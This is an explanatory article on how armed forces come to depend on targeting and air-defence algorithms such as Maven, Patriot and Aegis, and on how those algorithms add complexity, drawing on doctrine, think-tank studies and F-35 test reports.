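# Algorithmic dependence and system complexity in military weapons

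## What are algorithmic dependence and complexity in a weapons system?

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer carries out step by step. An armed force depends on an algorithm when it can no longer do a task at the speed, scale or quality it needs without it. A weapons system is complex when its behaviour depends on interactions among its parts that are hard to predict from the parts alone. Those parts include crews, radars and rules of engagement as well as software. Both ideas are older than artificial intelligence, but they have become pressing because armed forces now use algorithms at nearly every stage between spotting a target and checking whether the strike worked, and have begun to use them to draft intelligence reports and operational plans.

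### One target, six steps

Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher leaving its shelter, and nobody has planned a strike on it. American planners normally start work on a scheduled strike three or four days ahead, but here they may have only minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six steps for such a case: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software can be used in each step.

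To find the launcher, staff must first notice it in the video. A computer-vision model, which is software that recognises objects in images, can scan the video first. In the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, a yellow box then appears around the vehicle on the analyst's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. To fix the target, staff must confirm that the vehicle is a launcher and locate it precisely enough to hit. Software can line up the video with other evidence, such as radar or intercepted signals. The sensors must then track the vehicle. If they lose it when it passes under a bridge, staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again. Tracking software can match the truck from one frame or sensor to the next, but it can also mistake another truck for it.

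The step that doctrine calls "target" can take the longest. Staff check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. An algorithm in Maven ranks the available aircraft and other strike assets, which users can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator. Some munitions have software that can steer them over the last stretch if the link to the operator fails. Finally, staff use the sensors to assess the damage. In the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, suggests models that sort and interpret images could speed up this assessment and make it easier to explain to the commander.

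Suppose the model in the first step mistakenly marks a water tanker as a target. The ranking algorithm will still rank weapons to use against it. Doctrine guards against such errors by having people confirm the target's identity more than once, but the second check adds little if it relies on the same label as the first.

### Rules, learned patterns and language

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people should name the military software system they mean, because criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. For targeting, the most important differences are among rule-based automation, machine-learning recognition and language models.

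Aegis and Patriot belong to the first kind. Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles to defend warships against aircraft and missiles. Patriot does a similar job on land for the US Army, which first fielded it in 1984. Under defined conditions, both can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee human decision time before lethal engagements, points out that both nevertheless run on if-then code. The same input gives the same output, and engineers can in principle trace the cause of an accident.

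Somebody can always find the rule that led Patriot to fire, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than it sounds, because the rule may be wrong for the place where the system is used. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, calls its engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. This is partly because the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States built in the 1970s to meet a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded air, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

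A machine-learning model may contain no such rule, or at least none that a person wrote, because developers fit the model to examples. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives the example of software that identifies missiles in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. The software identifies a missile by how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. The output is probabilistic, and it is harder for the user to see what it is based on.

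Maven is the best-known military system built around such models. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces, at first largely because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The results come together in the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. The installation at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a detected target, compare ways to strike it, order the strike and watch the outcome without switching systems. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and NATO (2026) declared its own version fully operational in technical terms in June 2026.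 A senior Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, double the number in January (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

The third kind, the large language model, learns from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. Inside Maven, such models answer questions about documents that users upload, power assistants that users can build, and help staff look up what intelligence they may share with allies. They can also make recommendations. Sean Batir, formerly a chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, according to US officials cited in UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens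 Maven to all units*.

A language model's errors can be harder to catch than a vision model's. When a vision model errs, the analyst sees a box around the wrong object and can compare it with the picture, but a language model's error appears in a fluent paragraph. Crifasi gives the example of "destroy", which for an Army targeting officer means that the target cannot perform its main function for the rest of the mission. A general-purpose model may use the word in its ordinary sense. Crifasi was referring to models like Meta's LLaMA, and a newer one may well use the Army's definition, but a reader would still have to know that definition to notice a mistake.

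Maven is a decision-support system, which analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Such systems have existed since the 1970s. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This is the plainest definition available, but it is not settled, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a gap in current US policy. The distinction between the two types is still useful because a force can become dependent on either, and public debate has mostly concerned autonomous weapons.

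### Use, reliance and dependence

An analyst uses Maven when she opens it, and relies on it when she acts on what it shows, for instance by sending a drone to inspect a yellow box instead of another stretch of road. Over-reliance means relying on the software more than its accuracy in that situation warrants, so identifying it requires knowing the accuracy. If a detector is right 99% of the time over open desert but only half the time over a city, an analyst who accepts its boxes unchecked is behaving sensibly with desert footage but over-relying with city footage.

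A military force can depend on an algorithm whatever its members think of the software. The test is to remove the algorithm and see what the force can still do, how fast and how well.

Patriot is a fairly clear case of algorithmic dependence. Against aircraft, its crews can work in a semi-automatic mode, authorising each shot. Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part. Without automation, Patriot could not defend against these missiles.

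Maven is harder to judge. Before it existed, US forces found and struck targets with staff moving between disconnected terminals and sometimes working from printouts. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven has now replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Marine Corps has also replaced its manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application. US forces could return to the old methods only if the older systems still run and someone remembers how to use them. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that planning a thousand strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. He is describing his own company's product,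 so the figures deserve some caution. If they are even roughly right, a force without Maven could still plan those strikes, but much more slowly, so it depends on the software for speed, though perhaps not for the ability to plan them at all.

The answer also varies with the part removed. Until 2026 the language model inside Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon moved to models from several other suppliers, and Sankar says the change did not disrupt operations. If so, the Pentagon did not depend on Claude, but it may still depend on having a language model and on Palantir to integrate it.

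Dependence is not a fault in itself. Navies depend on radar, and nobody proposes going back to lookouts with binoculars. Dependence and over-reliance can also occur separately, since a force can depend entirely on software and still check every output, while a crew can put too much trust in a tool it could easily do without.

### Complicated and complex

A complicated system has many parts, but a person with the drawings and enough time can work out what it will do. The mechanical gunnery computer of an old battleship was one example. A complex system's behaviour can't be predicted from the drawings alone, because it depends on how the parts happen to combine.

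It does not take much to get from one to the other. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units kept the automatic mode on but put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before any shot. Each setting is easy to understand. Together they changed the meaning of an ordinary order: "bring your launchers to ready" sounds like preparation, but with the automatic mode on and a supposed ballistic missile on the screen, it makes the first available launcher fire. Whether that ends badly then depends on whether radar interference has produced a false track, and on whether the officer giving the order remembers which mode the batteries are in. (An order of this kind preceded the loss of a US Navy F-18.)

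All the code in that case was rule-based, so a system can be complex without machine learning. According to the ICRC, machine learning makes a system more likely to fail in ways that testers could not have anticipated, with errors that carry through every later function.

### In, on and out of the loop

Patriot's two modes also illustrate the usual terms for human involvement. In semi-automatic mode the operator is *in the loop*, meaning the system fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode the operator is *on the loop*, meaning the system fires unless a person stops it. A person is *out of the loop* when the weapon selects and engages targets and no one can step in, as can happen when an enemy jams a drone's radio link.

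The US military's revised joint targeting publication of April 2026 anticipates a shift along this scale. It says that humans currently initiate actions and foresees systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The publication also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

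That assurance covers less than it seems to, because it specifies only where the person sits in the procedure. Hawley watched the Army satisfy a requirement for "positive human control" with little more than someone's presence at the console, and concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The ICRC looks at the design of the software. When a program merges several judgements that people used to make separately into one recommendation, the person can only approve or refuse it, and is in effect judging whether to trust the program.

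In the launcher example, the officer has ten seconds, one screen, a label and a top-ranked weapon. She is in the loop but has no independent information to check the system against. A supervisor who is only on the loop, but has a separate source of information, a minute to spare and practice in overriding the system, may well contribute more to the decision. The ICRC similarly asks for a second source of information, time to deliberate and the practical ability to set the output aside. It grants that a well-designed system can help commanders weigh all the available information, as the law of war requires, and does not ask them to do without the software.

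People's own biases also affect how they use these systems. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system, or to wait for its alert, when other evidence should prompt a check. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is better than human judgment.

Most worries about algorithms in weapons rest on two claims. The first, which is not obviously true, is that each added algorithm makes the whole system more complex, and so harder for engineers and crews to predict, test and repair. Stanley says that staff used to move detections by hand among the eight or nine systems that Maven has combined into one, and to an operator the combined system must seem less complex. The second claim is that when a force depends on an algorithm, the algorithm's failure becomes an operational failure, because the force no longer has the people, skills and equipment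 to carry on without it. How much that matters depends partly on how well the force could ever operate without the algorithm, since crews without algorithms also lose targets and misidentify aircraft.

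## Why do armed forces rely on algorithms?

Armed forces rely on algorithms for jobs that leave people too little time, give them too much to look at, or need more staff than the force has. Commanders also fear that a rival who automates first will act faster than they can. The case for this reliance is very strong in missile defence and good in sorting images, but the benefits for protecting civilians are still mostly unproven.

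### Thirty seconds

Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 km from the base it protects, approaching at 1 km per second. The missile will arrive in 30 seconds, but the crew must decide sooner because the interceptor needs time to fly out. If the interceptor also flies at 1 km per second and the crew fires at once, it meets the missile 15 km from the base. If the crew takes 10 seconds to read the screen and decide, the interceptor meets the missile at 10 km, which leaves time for a second shot. If the crew takes 20 seconds, the interceptor meets the missile at 5 km, and a second one fired the moment the first missed would reach it only 2.5 km from the base. If six missiles arrive together, an officer who judges them one at a time has five seconds for each, and less once the interceptors' flight time is included.

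Extra staff would not help much, since they would have to agree within the same 30 seconds. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, traces the history of automated air defence in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Washington think tank CNAS. The US military began automating air defence after the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and sped up this work once it feared atomic bombers. By the late 1950s it had SAGE, a computer network that turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each aircraft. Patriot and Aegis later got automatic modes because a large raid could overwhelm their operators.

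Work also gives the example of the CBU-105, which US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It releases 40 small warheads over a group of armoured vehicles, and each warhead picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds. A rule that a person must approve every attack would require an impractical 40 operators, one for each warhead. Work worries that such a rule would push commanders back to unguided bombs, which do more damage around the target.

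Time pressure does not explain everything armed forces now automate. Planners normally have days to prepare a scheduled strike, and if they run short of time, it may be because their own commander has set a faster pace.

### Unwatched images and broken links

Without software, often nobody would examine a given satellite image. A program that marks the images worth opening can therefore be useful even if it misses a good deal, because analysts cannot find a launcher in an image they never open. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes did not have easy access to satellite images. Working by hand also gave them many chances for error.

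Jamming is another reason armed forces automate. A drone pilot needs a radio link to receive video from the drone and send it commands. If an enemy jams the link, the drone will turn back, crash or carry on under its own software. A commentary in the online magazine War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" as the US military prepares for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in which it would lack reliable communications.

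The case for letting software take over when a weapon loses its link to the pilot depends on what the software then has to do. Steering the last stretch to a vehicle the pilot has already chosen is a fairly narrow task, but searching a district for something to hit is a much wider one. After the 1991 Gulf War, US engineers developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel about 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It did well in tests, but according to CNAS, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and length of the search. A data link would have let a person call off the weapon, but it would have added cost and given the enemy another weakness to attack.

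### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco's study provides the best-known figure in favour of Maven. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army formation that deploys first in many crises, used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the 2003 cell.

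Probasco does not define "performance" in this passage or cite a source for the comparison. The word could mean targets per day, minutes per target, or something else. She was studying how the Army and its contractors built Maven. She and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. But the corps had reason to measure performance, because its commander judged the project by how efficiently it handled targets, so good data may well support the claim.

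The two cells also worked in different conditions. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was running Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. No real enemy was jamming the corps' links or hiding among civilians. The comparison does not cover how often either cell chose the wrong target, and the two headcounts may not include the same jobs. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, but the figure of 20 covers only the targeting cell.

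Even if the true saving were a tenth of the one reported, 20 people would be doing the work of 200, and any army short of trained staff would want that. Army leaders also hope Maven will let a firing unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack a target. If 20 people shared these equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Would fewer civilians die?

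Guided weapons are the best evidence that automation can spare civilians. According to CNAS, half of the bombs that US aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, so commanders sent up to 1,000 bombers at once. Guided weapons now typically miss by tens of feet or less, so fewer and smaller warheads do the job. But guidance only brings a weapon to the place somebody chose, and if the people there are civilians, a more accurate weapon is more likely to kill them.

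Work therefore argues that AI could help to prevent misidentification. He attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan to such mistakes, most of them made by people. His figure comes from an analysis by Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA, published in *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018). Work explains in a footnote that Lewis examined more than 1,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. In 50% of them, the person who decided to fire had mistaken civilians for a lawful target.

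That makes half of the incidents, whereas the figure in both Work's main text and Lewis's report is half of the casualties. The two shares can differ because some incidents harm more people than others. In one of Lewis's cases a sniper shot a single farmer, and in another, in Uruzgan province in 2010, helicopters caused 23 civilian casualties. Both shares are large, but they come from a war against fighters who did not wear uniforms. Lewis notes that US forces found it easier to tell soldiers from civilians during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

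A high rate of human error also doesn't show that software would make fewer errors, and Lewis's cases suggest that it would help with some mistakes and not others. In Kunar province in 2011, US soldiers saw figures digging on a ridge near a place from which the enemy had attacked them, one apparently with a weapon slung over the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. A vision model would have had to interpret the same distant shapes. In Uruzgan, image analysts noticed children in the convoy and told the drone's crew, but the soldiers who made the decision never heard about it. A shared display like Maven's might have shown them the warning, which I think is a better argument for the software than any claim about how well it identifies objects in images.

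Civilian casualties in Afghanistan fell, and Lewis credits changes in procedure. From 2009, the NATO-led force studied what normal civilian life looked like in an area before operating there, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would be less reliant on artillery and bombs. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Lewis found no apparent harm to the mission.

He still sees a role for software, for instance in learning those patterns of normal life and in estimating the damage a strike would do. He also proposes comparing how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people. If autonomous weapons did so less often, the legal requirement to take feasible precautions might favour using them. Work does not make this comparison. NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI, concluded that these weapons could reduce civilian casualties "if properly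 designed, tested, and used", and its conclusion depends mostly on that condition. When Patriot shot down the F-18 in Iraq, a case Lewis also covers, the software made the first mistake by classifying the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

### Orders to adopt

Competition with rivals is the main reason armed forces have acted on these arguments. CNA quotes China's stated aim of using AI to "seize the advantage in military competition", and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Both statements date from 2017 or earlier and are evidence of ambition more than of working systems. The evidence of use is firmer for NATO, which has its own version of Maven, and for Israel and Ukraine, which have both used AI to help find targets.

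In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to become an "AI-first" force in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. This was the Pentagon's third strategy in four years for speeding up AI, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth set up seven leading projects, including one to develop AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. He told every military department, combatant command and defence agency to name at least three more, although the US military already had more than 800 AI projects under way. He wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that can waive any internal requirement not set by law.

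Hegseth argues that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI that does not behave quite as intended. A rival's speed is a good reason to be fast enough to respond, but it does not show that a particular tool works. Two sides that reason this way can also push each other into moving faster than either would like. The Pentagon's top AI officer has nevertheless dismissed calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

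GenAI.mil, the subject of Graham's headline, gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 and passed one million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's AI website, which lists just over 1.6 million people as having used GenAI.mil at least once in its first six months (Department of War, 2026). Nearly all of them would have to be daily users. Use has grown, but much of it is office work, so it is weak evidence of how far weapons crews rely on algorithms.

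### How an option becomes a requirement

A headquarters where 200 people plan 100 strikes a day by hand might get new software that lets them finish by lunchtime. If the software fails, they can go back to planning by hand through the afternoon. Soldiers in Probasco's study were in roughly this position, and they switched off an algorithm when they noticed that it had become less accurate.

The commander then sees that the headquarters could plan 400 strikes a day and asks for that many. If the software failed now, output would fall to 100 a day, a level everyone had accepted a year earlier but would now consider a crisis. Next, the personnel office notices that 40 people can do the work with the software, and posts the other 160 to units that badly need them. Without the software, the remaining 40 could plan about 20 strikes a day, even if they kept all their old skills.

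Other units also plan around the speed the software provides. For example, an armoured brigade schedules its advance for the second morning because the headquarters has promised to destroy the enemy's air defences on the first day. If the software fails that day, soldiers who have never used it will advance under fire that their commanders expected to be gone. The force comes to depend on the software through a series of reasonable decisions, without anyone deciding that it should.

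Parts of this sequence are already visible in the United States. Tempo has risen. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets US forces could strike in a day at the start of the war with Iran. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of the system rose 89% from one month to the next during the campaign. Maven is absorbing older systems, and in June 2026 the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, an earlier search tool, into GenAI.mil. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government. Staff reassignment is harder to show. Probasco's figures suggest that a targeting cell can be small, but they are not evidence that the Army has moved the other people elsewhere.

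Official pressure makes it harder for armed forces to limit their reliance on algorithms. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink writes in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that carrying out the strategy "is not optional". Hegseth's memorandum makes usage and effect on the mission the two main measures of whether an AI system deserves more money, so soldiers who switch off a faulty algorithm lower its usage score. He also ordered a budget review of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. A commander could still turn the software off for one day of a week-long exercise, but spending the whole week rehearsing the manual method would put the exercise's funding at risk.

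## How do algorithms make a weapons system more complex?

An algorithm makes a weapons system more complex when it connects parts in ways that nobody can fully trace. It can also remove pauses in which somebody might notice a mistake. Machine learning makes the connections harder to trace because nobody specifies what the software should do in each case. But adding an algorithm does not always make a system more complex, because algorithms can make it simpler to operate and good design controls many of the extra connections.

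### Interactions and slack

The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished two properties of hazardous systems in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. Coupling is how quickly and surely trouble in one part reaches the others. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so people have few chances to step in.

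A headquarters whose departments communicate by telephone has many unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled because staff usually have time to query an odd request before acting on it. A rocket launcher that fires its whole salvo at one press of a button is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations, where the operators can't work out what is happening and don't have time to investigate. A "normal accident" differs from an ordinary breakdown because the operators cannot make sense of the events that lead to it, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in these systems, but other researchers disagree.

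An algorithm can reduce errors and tighten coupling at the same time. Suppose a clerk copies target coordinates from an intelligence terminal to an artillery terminal. She is slow and occasionally swaps two digits, but she might notice that a grid reference lies in the middle of a lake. Software that transfers the coordinates directly won't swap digits, but it removes her chance to notice the lake. *Viewpoint*, an essay that applies Perrow's framework to AI, predicts that as algorithms spread, more of them will interact directly in this way, and people will be unable to foresee how much harm the resulting systems can do.

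### Counting the connections

Part of the added complexity comes from the number of pairs of parts that could interact, which grows faster than the number of parts. In a system of n parts, each part could affect n − 1 others. Since n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten parts have 45 possible pairs and twenty have 190, so doubling the parts more than quadruples the pairs. A twenty-first part would add another 20.

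US Central Command's Maven has 179 data sources, which make 15,931 possible pairs. An engineer who spent an hour on each pair would need about eight years of full-time work.

The number of pairs is only a rough guide to the danger. Most pairs will never matter. A weather feed and a list of fuel depots, for example, can sit in the same system for years without affecting each other. Counting pairs also leaves out failures that need more than two parts, and twenty parts have 1,140 possible groups of three. The Patriot accident with the F-18 involved an automatic mode, a launcher setting, a false missile track and an ambiguous order, and no two of these would have fired the missile by themselves.

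### A system that advises on war

*Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) sorts the complexity that AI adds into three categories: interactive and nonlinear complexity, software complexity, and dynamic complexity. Assaad and Williams, both engineers at the Australian National University, illustrate the categories with an imaginary decision-support system that helps a national leader decide whether to use force. As far as they know, no government uses AI for this decision, except indirectly through intelligence work.

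The imaginary system has three groups of models. The first monitors sensor networks for departures from peacetime, such as missile launches or unusual traffic on strategic routes. The second searches intelligence data, news reports, policy briefs and transcripts for anything out of the ordinary. Their results go into a threat analysis, which is sent to both the leader and the third group. The third group combines the analysis with maps and information about available forces and the adversary's movements, then suggests how to use force effectively. The leader also has human advisers and may ignore the models' output.

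In a system with interactive and nonlinear complexity, a fault in one part can cause faults in others, and the eventual effect may have no obvious relation to the cause. Suppose a faulty sensor counts some trains twice. The threat analysis then indicates a military build-up, and the strategy models, which rely on that analysis, recommend an early strike. To the leader, the warning and the plan seem to support each other, although the plan is based on the warning. If the software changes its advice once the threat score passes a cut-off, a small overcount might have no effect when the score is far below the cut-off but reverse the recommendation when it is just below. An engineer investigating the strange recommendation has to trace it back through several models to find the faulty sensor.

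Software complexity comes from the models themselves. Nobody can predict every output of a learned model or always reconstruct how the model produced it. If the system recommends a blockade and an adviser asks why, the engineers may be unable to tell her whether the main reason was troop movements or a single odd newspaper report. She also can't safely dismiss an odd result as a mistake, because some of the models are meant to find anomalies. Assaad and Williams call this a loss of knowledge and write that it grows with the intelligence of the system. That is slightly oversimplified, since a small undocumented program can also baffle its owners, but large neural networks are certainly hard to interpret.

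Dynamic complexity is a looser category that covers the speed and scale of the data, as well as how fast AI develops and spreads, which Assaad and Williams think is too fast for regulators. The most concrete problem is that the software combines data of different ages into one picture. A satellite image from six hours ago might show a tank battalion in its barracks, while a phone call intercepted ten minutes ago places it on a road 150 km away. Both were correct when collected, but software that treats both as current may report two battalions. A time stamp on each item helps if it reaches the leader's screen, but a threat score calculated from both has no single age.

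The training data may also be out of date. In the imaginary system, the model of the adversary's movements was trained on data collected and labelled for civilian purposes, presumably in peacetime. It is therefore likely to be least reliable when the adversary starts preparing for war, which is when the leader most needs it. The example does not show how often these problems would occur, and its strategic stakes are higher than in most targeting work. But Maven also merges many sources, and an officer choosing between strikes could face the same problems on a smaller scale.

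### Five stages at 95 per cent

Suppose a targeting chain has five stages: detecting a vehicle, locating it, tracking it, identifying it and estimating the harm to civilians. Each stage is right 95% of the time. If a mistake at one stage doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Nearly one target in four would have an error at some stage.

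In practice the errors are rarely independent, because the stages often work from the same data. Suppose all five use video from the same drone, and each is right 99% of the time in clear weather but only 79% of the time in fog. If four days in five are clear, each stage still averages 95%. Even if the errors are otherwise independent, the chain is right about 95% of the time on clear days and about 31% of the time in fog. Its overall average is about 82%, higher than 77% because the errors bunch together on foggy days. A commander who expected 77% would still greatly overestimate the chain's accuracy in fog.

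Shared data does more damage when one stage is supposed to check another. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of errors will both miss only one error in 400. If they rely on the same flawed label and fail on the same cases, they will both miss one in 20. In the imaginary system that advises on war, the strategy models cannot check the threat analysis because they use its results as fixed inputs. A stage that receives a false input may also perform worse than it did in testing, if engineers tested it with correct inputs.

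### What machine learning adds

Many of these problems could also arise with ordinary software, but machine learning differs in lacking a written specification. A customer who orders ordinary software can set out what the program should do, and engineers can check the program against that document. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) points out that developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour as logic without relying on outside data. Nobody can write a rule that picks out every missile launcher from above, so developers give the model labelled pictures instead. These pictures partly take the place of a specification. If they include no launchers under snow, nobody has settled what the model should do in winter, and users may not discover how it behaves in snow until they are relying on it.

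Ordinary military software can lack a usable specification too. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts why the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned missile shield. The software would have had to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics the United States could not know for certain before the battle, and which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. Parnas concluded that nobody could write precise requirements for such a program and that the AI of his time would not help. Machine learning has since greatly improved image recognition, but developers still have no training images of a decoy that the enemy has never shown.

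Sculley and colleagues described another difficulty, entanglement, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so changing, adding or removing one can alter how it uses all the others.

Suppose a model recognises launchers by their shape and engine heat. The old camera produced blurred pictures, so the model gave more weight to heat. When the army fits a sharper camera and the developers retrain the model, it gives more weight to shape and its test score goes up. But it now mistakes the enemy's wooden decoys for launchers because they have the right shape. It used to reject them because they had no engine heat, and the heat sensor hasn't changed. If the developers had kept the old model with the new camera, the sharper pictures might have differed too much from its training pictures for it to recognise launchers reliably.

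A programmer who changes one rule in an ordinary program can at least search the code for other rules that refer to it. In a neural network, the response to one input depends on many numbers that also affect the responses to other inputs, so adjusting them to change one response can change others. Developers can measure the overall change by running the model on test pictures, but they will miss a change that matters only in conditions the pictures don't show.

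### Thirteen versions of one update

An update can also break distant parts of conventional software, and the F-35 fighter is an example. The aircraft has more than 20 million lines of code, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's summary of a Bloomberg report. *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), compares the last three software versions for aircraft that use the older TR-2 computers.

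| Software version | Test iterations planned | Test iterations needed | Months from first development flight to release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 | No |

In the year to September 2025, operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports about 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned capabilities that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E takes this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing, which checks that new code works with the rest of the system and has not broken anything. Some of the delay may therefore reflect poor practice more than complexity, but the two are hard to separate because a program with more interactions also needs more of this testing.

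The newer TR-3 computers also caused problems, although at first they only had to run the capabilities that TR-2 aircraft already had. The programme disabled some combat capabilities to make the software more stable. By the end of September 2025, 158 of the 812 F-35s delivered had TR-3, but the US services had not received a combat-capable TR-3 aircraft. DOT&E described the TR-2 software version 30R08 as "predominantly unusable" for use in further operational tests, a phrase Vedomosti mistakenly applies to the TR-3 software. The latest TR-3 software was also unsuitable for dedicated operational testing.

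Programme officials put the delay to combat-capable TR-3 aircraft at three years and blamed both hardware and software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, says that the wider Block 4 modernisation effort will cost over $6 billion more than originally estimated and finish at least five years late. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes biggest-ever F-35 deal* reported in October 2026 that the TR-3 delays were continuing and that the whole programme's cost had risen by about $51 billion since late 2023. Software was one of several causes.

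Readiness has also fallen. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that F-35s could perform all of their missions 38% of the time in fiscal year 2021 and 25% of the time in fiscal year 2025. According to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), Air Force officials attributed part of the drop in fiscal year 2025 to scarce parts, corrosion, and new jets that could not do their missions because of software delays.

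DOT&E does not attribute these delays to machine learning, and the complaint is not new. In 2016, the Atlantic Council's *If software is making the world indecipherable* quoted a US Air Force officer who described the military's latest software projects as "beyond human comprehension". He thought they were so big and complex that engineers could only patch them after a problem appeared. An air force that adds learned models to such a program is adding them to a system its engineers already struggle to understand.

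### The work around the software

Software creates work for people as well as for other software. Lindsay approaches this through economics, arguing that AI automates prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as the identity of a vehicle in a picture. When a product becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter and jam. Automation lowers the cost of prediction, so it makes good data more valuable, along with people's judgment about what to predict and what to do with the answer.

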